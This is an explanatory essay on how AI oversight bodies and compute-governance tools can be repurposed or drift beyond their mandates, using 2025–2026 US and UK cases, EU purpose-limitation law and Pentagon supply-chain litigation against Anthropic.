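# Keeping AI oversight bodies to their purpose: safeguards against repurposing and mission creep

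## What does it mean for an oversight body to be repurposed?

An AI oversight body is a public or international institution that tests, inspects, licenses or monitors the development of artificial intelligence. It mainly oversees frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, often by overseeing compute, the processing power used to train and run those models. Governments want such bodies to find dangerous capabilities before a model reaches the public, to enforce limits on training, or to check that another country is keeping its side of an agreement. This work requires access to company secrets and sometimes the power to refuse permission. A later government could use the same access and power for other aims.

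Oversight bodies have different information and powers in different countries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty technical mechanisms, describes the UK's AI Security Institute as an evaluator that tests models before release by agreement with their developers, without a statutory mandate. An institute in that position gets early access to unreleased models and accumulates test results showing what each model can do and where its safeguards fail. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to report serious incidents, among other extra duties. In the United States, an October 2023 executive order required large developers and cloud companies to report to the government, and cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Another order revoked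 it in January 2025, though Ansari takes the episode as evidence that a government can run such a scheme.

Chip registers are still a proposal, which Ansari rates as achievable in the near term. Each advanced chip would carry an identifier, and the register would track it from the factory through its owners to its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. A register of large computing users would need less new work, because cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw. Classifiers using such records have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, at least when nobody was trying to fool them. The companies collect these records for billing and fraud detection, so an oversight body that asks for them is making a secondary use of the data from the start, meaning a use other than the one that justified collecting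 it.

Another power is to delay or stop a release. The US government used it for a time in 2026 over Anthropic's model Claude Fable, according to Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

### Repurposing, mission creep and function creep

Repurposing means using an oversight body's powers, data or staff for a purpose other than the one they were given for. Mission creep is the gradual growth of a body's mandate beyond its original scope. The two overlap, but a body can be repurposed overnight with no change to its mandate, and mission creep can happen through a series of open, lawful votes.

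Writers on surveillance prefer a third term, function creep. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) observed that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but nobody had written a paper on the concept. Koops defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". "Proper activity" implies that somebody once settled what the system was for. "Transformative" means a change of kind, even if each step looked like a little more of the same. The change is contestable because it went unnoticed, so people never had the debate that a change of kind deserves. This definition fits a chip register, but not a director who holds up a competitor's release to please a minister, since no data system has changed. Repurposing is a wider term that covers both.

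The "proper activity" of an AI governance tool can be hard to define even at the start. In location tracking, for example, a server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough reply proves that the chip is nearby. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reported that the US AI Action Plan of 2025 endorsed "location verification features" for enforcing export controls. Ansari lists the same technique for checking compliance with treaties. When a tool has both purposes from the start, there is no clear baseline for proving that its use later drifted.

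*Mobility, control and technology in border areas* (Dekkers, 2019), a doctoral thesis on Dutch border policing, draws on earlier scholars for five conditions that explain why some systems drift from their purpose: no clear policy on how to use the technology, an unmet demand for some function, a small first change that sets a precedent, spare technical capability, and a political shift that provides a reason for the change. The thesis studies Amigo-boras, a camera system that the Dutch border police introduced in August 2012. It used automatic risk profiles to select vehicles near the Belgian and German borders for immigration checks. Officers could not begin these checks on suspicion of a crime such as drug trafficking. From 28 January 2016, the force could also use the cameras for crime control.

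Two details of that history are relevant to oversight bodies. First, both politicians and officers on the road called for wider checks, so the pressure need not start with a government that has bad intentions. Second, the cameras, whose use later spread, were partly a response to a legal limit. After European court rulings in 2010, Dutch law capped the highway checks at six hours a day and ninety hours a month per road, and the force turned to data analysis to get more out of the remaining hours.

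### Five routes

Suppose a country sets up a Model Safety Office. The law requires it to test whether frontier models can help with biological weapons, keep a register of advanced chips and their largest users, and block the release of any model that fails the test.

After a summer of riots, Parliament might amend the law to add "threats to public order" to the harms that justify holding a model back, and the oversight office might then begin testing how chatbots answer questions about the government.

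An oversight body can be repurposed without a vote if the law is reinterpreted. For example, if the statute mentions "risks to national security" and a new legal memorandum concludes that dependence on cheap foreign software is such a risk, the body can withhold clearance from a foreign company's model indefinitely.

A change of leadership or chain of command can repurpose an oversight body without changing the text of its mandate or how that text is interpreted. For example, a minister might replace the director with an ally. Models from companies that have criticised the minister then spend months in the testing queue, while a friendly company's model clears it in a week.

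The data may also pass to another agency. The immigration service might ask for the register of computing users because it lists the foreign researchers who run large jobs. The office's own work would not change, and most of its staff might never learn where the register went. Something similar has happened with EURODAC, a European fingerprint database for identifying asylum seekers and irregular migrants. Dekkers notes that authorities now also use it against terrorism.

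Finally, the technical tool can receive a new rule to enforce. Suppose every chip on the register needs a periodic licence to run, and the office stops renewing licences for a university where students are on strike. Ansari describes one version of this mechanism, a scheme from RAND researchers called offline licensing, in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. The chip checks whether a licence's signature is valid and current, but it cannot check why somebody withheld the next one. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, counts it as an advantage of FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a proposed secure component for AI chips that checks or enforces agreed rules) that its rules are programmable and updatable, because obsolete regulations then do not pile up. That is a fair point about regulation, but the same property would also be useful to a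 later controller who wanted to enforce different rules.

These routes are easy to combine. For example, a new director can commission a new memorandum that permits data to be shared outside the body. Some routes are much easier for outsiders to notice than others. An amendment leaves a bill, a debate and a vote, whereas a changed rule on a licence server may leave no visible trace.

### The warnings in the AI literature

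Advocates of compute governance were among the first to list its dangers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for governing AI through compute, with options including an international chip registry, mandatory reporting and remote enforcement through hardware. It also warns of threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic information, and concentration of power. Gomes quotes its statement that compute governance can also be used to "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful ...".

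Vipra's *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* argues that effective controls would let governments monitor and shut down any computing they found inconvenient, including ordinary business under a state that favours certain firms. Vipra cites the precedent of facial recognition, which police adopt to find missing children and then use for mass surveillance. Vipra also argues that if the controls push China and others to build their own chips, the controls will fail to reach their intended targets, but governments will still be able to watch everybody else.

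The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) warns that access could be denied for political reasons. It argues that customers at home and abroad would fear that Washington could switch off their computing clusters, and that American policymakers would be outraged if a foreign government tried the same on them. Ansari, who is broadly sympathetic to hardware governance, similarly calls the power to disable chips remotely "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states will refuse to accept.

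These warnings rest on an analogy with other surveillance technology. Gomes calls the concern "not hypothetical" and cites Vipra for the view that function creep makes abuse likely, but Vipra makes the milder claim that such controls would make monitoring and shutdowns possible and perhaps easy. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as still needing research and development. Registers and cloud records are the nearer danger because they need no new chip.

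The most direct reply comes from an Astral Codex Ten post defending "Plan A". Semafor reported in July 2026 that the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had proposed this plan for the US and China to pause frontier research together. Chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would register and submit to inspection, and the chips would eventually carry software that lets either country halt them. The post compares this with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, where factories and pharmacies register and a database records each sale, and points out that those rules have not put anyone under constant surveillance.

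The comparison does show that close regulation of a small industry can stay within that industry. It is weaker for the halting software, because no pharmaceutical register lets an official switch anything off remotely. The post's other drug example is a counterexample, since the post says the ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. The post also concedes that a less idealistic government could enact the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as a ban on training new open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), and drop the parts that spread it, such as the duty to publish algorithms. Defenders judge the rules as written, while critics judge what the equipment would permit under the worst plausible successor. Which view is nearer the truth depends on how often successors have actually used what they inherited.

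### Grading what happened

Older institutions supply that history, and a scale of four outcomes makes a fingerprint database comparable with a weapons inspectorate.

| Outcome | What happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse made impossible | The data or power did not exist in a form that anybody could turn to the new end | The design itself, proof of deletion, a request that came back empty |
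| Attempted and blocked | Somebody tried, and a court, board, key holder or official stopped it before it took effect | Judgments, refusals, minutes |
| Exposed and reversed | The new use ran for a time, came to light and ended | An inquiry, plus evidence that the practice stopped |
| Left standing | The new use continued, whether secretly, openly or under a law that caught up with it | Current practice, amended statutes |

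The grade depends on what happens to the use, regardless of any penalty. If a minister resigns over a scandal but the practice continues, the outcome is "left standing". The same applies if a legislature makes the use lawful after the fact. By this test, the Dutch cameras were in the bottom row when Dekkers wrote. The scale measures only whether a boundary held, so this grade doesn't settle whether the police should have had the cameras for crime control. Dekkers says that a new purpose is neither good nor bad in itself.

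The evidence has a bias that careful grading can't remove, because prevented misuse leaves few traces. An official who reads the statute, sees that a request would fail and never makes it produces no document. The top row is affected most, since the case for "impossible" usually has to rest on an argument from design rather than an event. Scandals also leave inquiries, court files and newspaper archives, while a register that did its job for thirty years and then closed attracts little attention. Both effects make safeguards look worse than they are. Misuse that stays secret has the opposite effect, and there must be some, since Koops includes imperceptibility in the definition.

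The pessimism about function creep that is common in the field should be tempered, because the written record is worst at covering systems that kept to their purpose. De Vries (2011), in *Hoe waarschijnlijk is function creep?* ("How likely is function creep?"), judged it almost impossible to prevent, and thought democratic control and checks and balances could curb the abuse only in part. Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, called it an inherent feature of innovation, but one that citizens could restrain if governments were more open. Either may be right, but judging how likely function creep is requires counting the systems that avoided it as well as those that didn't. Case histories can show how a safeguard fails and, where somebody documented a refusal, that it can work, but not how often either happens.

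### Six safeguards

Repurposing by amendment is the hardest to prevent, because a legislature can usually repeal a safeguard by the same vote that widens the power. The six safeguards below mostly address the other routes to repurposing.

- Purpose limitation, a legal rule that a power or data set may serve only stated ends, should block reinterpretation and the passing of data to other agencies.
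- Data minimisation, which means collecting only the data a task needs and deleting it when the task is done, should leave another agency with little to ask for, and a new director or an amending parliament with little to exploit.
- Privacy-preserving verification, a check that shows whether a developer followed a rule and discloses as little else as possible (a single bit, in the barest form that Sastry and colleagues describe), should close the data route at its source and make a technical tool harder to turn to spying.
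- Multi-party control, an arrangement in which an action needs the consent of several separate parties, should stop a replaced leadership from acting alone and stop any one party from loading a new rule into the chips.
- An independent board, whose members the government of the day is not supposed to direct, should hold out against a change in the chain of command and against convenient new readings of the law.
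- A transparency mandate, a legal duty to publish rules, decisions or statistics, closes no route by itself but should bring all five into view, above all the quiet ones: reinterpretation, data transfers and new technical rules.

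## Has government oversight of AI already changed purpose?

The US government's office for testing AI models has had three names in three years. Congress has never written its duties into law, so the office had almost none of the six safeguards when a new administration took it over in 2025. In the other American cases, officials reinterpreted older statutes on exports and consumer deception in 2026.

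### Three names for one office

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its first tasks were to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and run a consortium on responsible development. The institute could not order companies to do anything, but voluntary agreements with developers let its staff test models before release.

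The US AI Safety Institute nearly disappeared by accident. On the first day of Trump's second term, the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay from early 2025, noted that these included nearly everyone at the institute. The firings did not happen. The essay also defended the institute against a suspicion in Washington that it existed to make AI "woke" or to censor it. According to the essay, no known institute document fitted the charge, but it argued that the Biden administration had invited the suspicion by stretching "AI safety" to cover misinformation and algorithmic bias as well as catastrophe. A mandate that broad lets the next government claim that it is only returning the body to its real purpose.

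On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", though he also said the centre would make sure that commercial systems stayed secure. CAISI became the industry's main government contact for testing. Its staff would still evaluate cyber, biological and chemical risks, with a new emphasis on rival countries' models and any backdoors in them. They also had to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

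Investing News Network saw a sharp ideological break with the old institute, while MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie was closer to right about the testing, since two sources told Transformer for its 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that it had carried on as before. The 2025 renaming looks like ordinary policy change, because an elected government announced it openly and no statute had fixed the institute's purpose. The duty to argue against foreign regulation fits less well with the center's other work, because a tester that also promotes the products has a reason to go easy on them. Still, the critics in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 report, worried that officials might alter findings but cited no case in which they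 had.

In 2026 the centre came under a different kind of pressure. In April the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with that company, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. In May the White House told the centre to take down an announcement about work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order. Staff kept testing models, but for use inside government.

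The Journal's sources described this partly as a turf fight. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in model evaluation, while other officials complained that a new group was getting work CAISI already did. OpenAI argued for preserving the centre's power. There is a fair security reason to keep some results private, since a report on how well a model finds software flaws would also interest attackers. The halt was not total. The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the instruction to stop. Reports on foreign rivals may have been easier to clear.

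That page uses the centre's third name. In late September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and the centre's name changed to match. This was a change of label, since the centre's tasks closely match the 2025 list that SSTI summarised, with "SI" in place of "AI".

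More seriously, AP reported in November, citing two anonymous former government officials, that officials had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. By then Burns's successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The White House did not respond to AP's specific questions. Some people see an advantage in the arrangement, since closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, and $10 million a year is little for the job. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection and civil rights.

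"Loss of independence" describes the removal, the publication halt and the reporting line better than "repurposing" does. As far as anyone outside can tell, the centre still tests models for dangerous capabilities. It never had legal independence, so the White House broke no rule by taking control of an executive office. But it had some independence in practice, because its director had technical standing and it was free to publish what staff found. The White House removed much of both in about two months. The claim about the reporting line comes from two unnamed sources, so it is the least certain of the three.

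### The British institute

The British government had dropped the word "safety" a few months before Lutnick did. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, to be run jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

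This was also ordinary policy change, and on paper it mostly narrowed the remit. But Transformer found in mid-2026 that the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, and seemed to have more influence across government, although neither body has direct regulatory powers. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The similar name changes evidently did not determine how useful either body would be.

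The British institute has moved closer to the security services, however. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. The appointment may simply reflect where the expertise is. But in Dekkers's work on border policing, one condition for drift is a small first change that sets a precedent. The institute's shared team with the Home Office could become such a change if the Home Office starts to want the institute's test access for investigations. Nothing in Transformer's account suggests that this has happened.

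### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra guardrails to make it fit for public use. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own employees, unless his department granted a licence. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and its report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason why the restriction was necessary. Nobody could use Fable 5 by that evening because, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for all customers to be sure of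 complying.

The trigger was a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon had found one in Fable 5, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials. Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor, as the think tank CEPA (2026) pointed out. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau for export controls, later declined to confirm or deny the Jassy report to a House committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he testified, but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

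The White House and Anthropic disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. The White House called the order "a last resort" after a credible partner raised concerns. A former official said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the president will force a company to make changes if it is slow to address problems. According to CEPA, Anthropic says it got a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details and no genuine request to cooperate. The company had heard only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

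An independent assessment would help to settle this. Kessler told the committee that NIST's testing centre is responsible for assessments. Transformer reported that the centre seems to have tested Fable days before the shutdown, but that the results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people with access to the president. The White House had already told the testers to stop publishing such assessments.

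Two weeks later Lutnick partly relented. In a letter of 26 June he wrote that Anthropic's engagement had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and he allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5, the public version, remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models".

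### Does a prompt cross a border?

Kessler's bureau acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that a transaction now needs a licence. Lutnick gave two legal grounds. The first was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which exists to keep goods from military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second was a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that the first ground fit oddly, since section 744.22 concerns a set list of countries and the order applied to foreign nationals of every country.

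The larger question is whether anything was exported at all. Users send Fable prompts and receive answers, while its weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, stay on Anthropic's side of the connection. Under export rules, giving a foreign national controlled technology or source code inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access does not count as a release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Fable's users never see its weights, architecture or source code.

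Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. If foreign users can reproduce a model's capability from its answers, giving them access begins to look like transferring that capability. The Harvard essay counters that the regulations expressly exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though an engineer can, with effort, work back from it to source code.

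Rozenshtein (2026) was less sceptical, calling the legal authority plausible and the facts murky in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He has also suggested that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to build a controlled item. That would avoid the problem of release, because the user receives the answer. However, Lutnick's letter applied the licence requirement to the models themselves, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) described Commerce's claim of jurisdiction over a model and over access to it as novel. There was a partial precedent. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had controlled exports of models, though it generally exempted emerging technologies from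 the deemed-export rule out of concern for domestic business.

On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Commerce twelve questions, including whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act and whether other available models had the same capability (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler answered in July that an "is informed" letter does not necessarily go through the same interagency process as an ordinary licence. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

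Even if a court found the order lawful, it could still be repurposing, because that depends on the end for which a power is used. This case is fairly close. The government can argue that an AI system able to find and exploit software flaws, with its guardrails off, is just what a foreign military-intelligence service would want, so the order was a security measure under a security law. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough, and Reddie suggests that shutting everyone out may also have served a political purpose for the company. But a power to stop diversion abroad led in practice to a worldwide recall of a consumer product over a defect in its safeguards, and Congress has not given anyone the power to order such a recall. I would call this repurposing by reinterpretation, though the new purpose is close to the original one.

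### What outlasted the order

Anthropic's undertakings are a clearer sign of a change of purpose than the order itself. In early June Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. The executive order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported, and critics called the June letter a licensing system by another name. By the end of the month Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on the release of models that did not yet exist. Licensing systems involve approval before release, and Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

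Other companies were also affected. OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first gave the model to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Anthropic's position is that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process with clear rules and a technical basis.

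On the outcome scale, the restriction counts as exposed and reversed, since it was public and ended after eighteen days. The legal interpretation behind it still stands. In his July testimony, S&P Global reported, Kessler warned that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread when its developer stays out of the scheme created by Trump's June order, which is supposed to be voluntary. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* had already predicted that the order would become a standing tool for this administration or a later one to use against any company that became inconvenient.

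Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, went further in October. His department has its own dispute with Anthropic over supply-chain designations, and he is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. Trump set up that task force to spend 120 days on recommendations about AI risk, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Michael's part of it includes the government's relations with the laboratories. In a video interview with The Information, reporters asked him whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and he said they were. Stan (2026) adds in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that he cited past limits on exporting encryption and pointed to the June episode as proof that the government would act. By his account, Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken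 model and was under controls within two hours.

The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* presents this as a vow, and "cooperate" is the reporters' word. In the sentence that Stan quotes directly, Michael says only that the president would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue", which is compatible with a narrow security power. But he also agreed that export controls can keep companies in line. That goes beyond a narrow security power because the aim becomes obedience, and a company can be uncooperative without endangering anyone. If the administration used the controls that way, it would clearly be repurposing them. So far this is a threat, but it could change how companies behave even if it is never carried out.

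The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes that argument about the voluntary agreements that AI companies have signed. It calls Michael's statement possible "jawboning", in which officials extract an agreement by hinting at penalties that no rule defines. It also argues that a company cannot challenge a decision if the government never publishes its reasons. Legion Legaltech's suit shows that somebody can file a challenge, but Cato is right that secrecy makes a challenge harder to win.

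### Bias as deception

On 1 July 2026, the day after Lutnick lifted the controls, the US consumer protection and competition agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The FTC (2026) said that companies that distort a system's answers to pursue undisclosed ideological objectives could be deceiving their customers, in violation of the FTC Act. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek public comment. Trump had ordered the statement in December 2025 as part of an attempt to override state AI laws.

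The proposal is narrower than Cato's summary, which describes the commission as pursuing any ideological bias. Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the proposal does not cover ordinary errors, and that a company may pursue aims other than accuracy if it tells users clearly enough. A line deep in the terms of service would not be enough. The commission's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct for "historical injustices" when it answers a factual question. According to SAN's *FTC takes aim at AI bias*, the commission also does not plan to stop companies from setting limits that prevent cyberattacks.

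The government argues that it is applying existing law to a new product. Companies advertise their systems as accurate and customers believe them, so secretly steering the answers deceives those customers. Critics answer that somebody must then decide which answers are accurate and which are ideological. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, considers the deception theory fairly aggressive and finds no meaningful argument in the statement for overriding state law, although that was the stated reason for writing it.

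The FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy is mission creep at the proposal stage. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the commission's earlier AI work mostly concerned false claims about what a product could do, which can be tested. Ideological slant is much harder to test for, and the party in power has an interest in the result. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the final policy would advance Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, an industrial aim that has little to do with protecting customers from deception. A policy statement creates no new duties by itself, so the first enforcement case would show whether the commission confines itself to hidden steering or goes after answers the administration dislikes.

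## Does writing a purpose into law keep a power within it?

The disputes over export controls and the FTC's policy were both about how far officials could stretch the words of an older statute. Purpose limitation is meant to settle that question in advance by writing the permitted uses into the statute. It has several times stopped officials who read an old law in a new way, when the text was narrow and someone could sue. It has done little to stop legislatures from later adding a second purpose.

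### The European rule and its exceptions

The best-known version is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 5(1)(b) requires anyone who holds personal data to collect it for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and forbids further processing that is incompatible with them. A new use can therefore differ from the original one and still be lawful. Research, statistics and public archiving count as compatible if certain safeguards are in place. For other uses, Article 6(4) lists factors that the holder must weigh:

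- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the holder and the people concerned
- the nature of the data, with extra care for categories such as health or ethnic origin
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes)

Suppose the immigration service asks the imaginary Model Safety Office for its register of large computing users. The office compiled the register to find dangerous AI training, which has nothing to do with residence permits. The researchers on the register had no choice about being on it, and the new use could lead to their deportation. Pseudonymising the names would make the register useless to the immigration service, so no safeguard helps much. The request fails the test fairly easily. But the office applies the test itself,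 and a regulator or court may review its decision only later, if somebody complains.

The immigration service can also avoid the test. Under Article 6(4), the test does not apply if the people concerned consent, or if EU or national law permits the new use as a necessary and proportionate way to protect one of the aims in Article 23. Those aims include national security, defence, public security, the prosecution of crime, taxation and other important public interests. The parliament that created the Model Safety Office could therefore open its register with a short act. An existing law on criminal evidence may be enough. Outside Europe, a law of that kind gave Singapore's police access to contact-tracing data.

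European courts can still ask whether such a law is necessary and proportionate. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks above ordinary EU legislation, also requires that data processing serve specified purposes. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Data Retention Directive, under which phone companies stored records of everyone's calls, partly because it did not properly restrict how the authorities could later use them. Few other legal systems give a court that much power over a legislature's change of purpose.

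The GDPR would also miss much of what an AI oversight body holds. It protects information about living people, so a list of a company's chips or of ways to break an unreleased model's safeguards would mostly fall outside it. Police forces handle data under a separate directive, which lets them use it for a new law-enforcement purpose if a law authorises this and the use is necessary and proportionate. National security lies outside EU law.

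### One company, two definitions

Legislatures can attach purposes to powers as well as to data, usually by defining the danger a power is meant to address. Two American courts tested such definitions in 2026, when Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision to call it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon uses these procurement powers as a buyer to keep suppliers out of its systems. Although they are not powers of an AI oversight body, the cases are useful here because the two courts considered nearly the same facts under differently worded statutes.

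The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he warned, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media.

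Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March under two laws, and the law firm Jones Walker explains that each led to a different court. A challenge to the designation under the older law went to Judge Rita Lin in California. The newer law has its own review procedure, which sends cases directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
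|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might do harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Less intrusive measures | Secretary must find that none is reasonably available | Secretary must find that none is reasonably available |
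| Ruling | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin gave her reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Congress wrote § 3252 because it feared that suppliers might slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military networks. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Lin read the statute's definition as covering covert acts and hacks, but Anthropic had openly refused a contract term and publicly explained why.

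The government's justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract for the Pentagon. Michael argued that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" and might have hidden backdoors in its model. The government backed away from the backdoor claim after Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once it runs on military systems. That left the claim that the Pentagon could no longer trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin answered that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or being stubborn about terms. If it did, she wrote, the limits on the Secretary's discretion would be meaningless.

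Hegseth also skipped the steps that Congress and the Pentagon required instead of ordinary hearings. He had to explain to congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered, but in six identical letters he asserted that none was available without discussing any. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. Hegseth had forbidden every military contractor to do any business with Anthropic, and the government conceded that no statute allowed this. Lin also found that the measures punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process.

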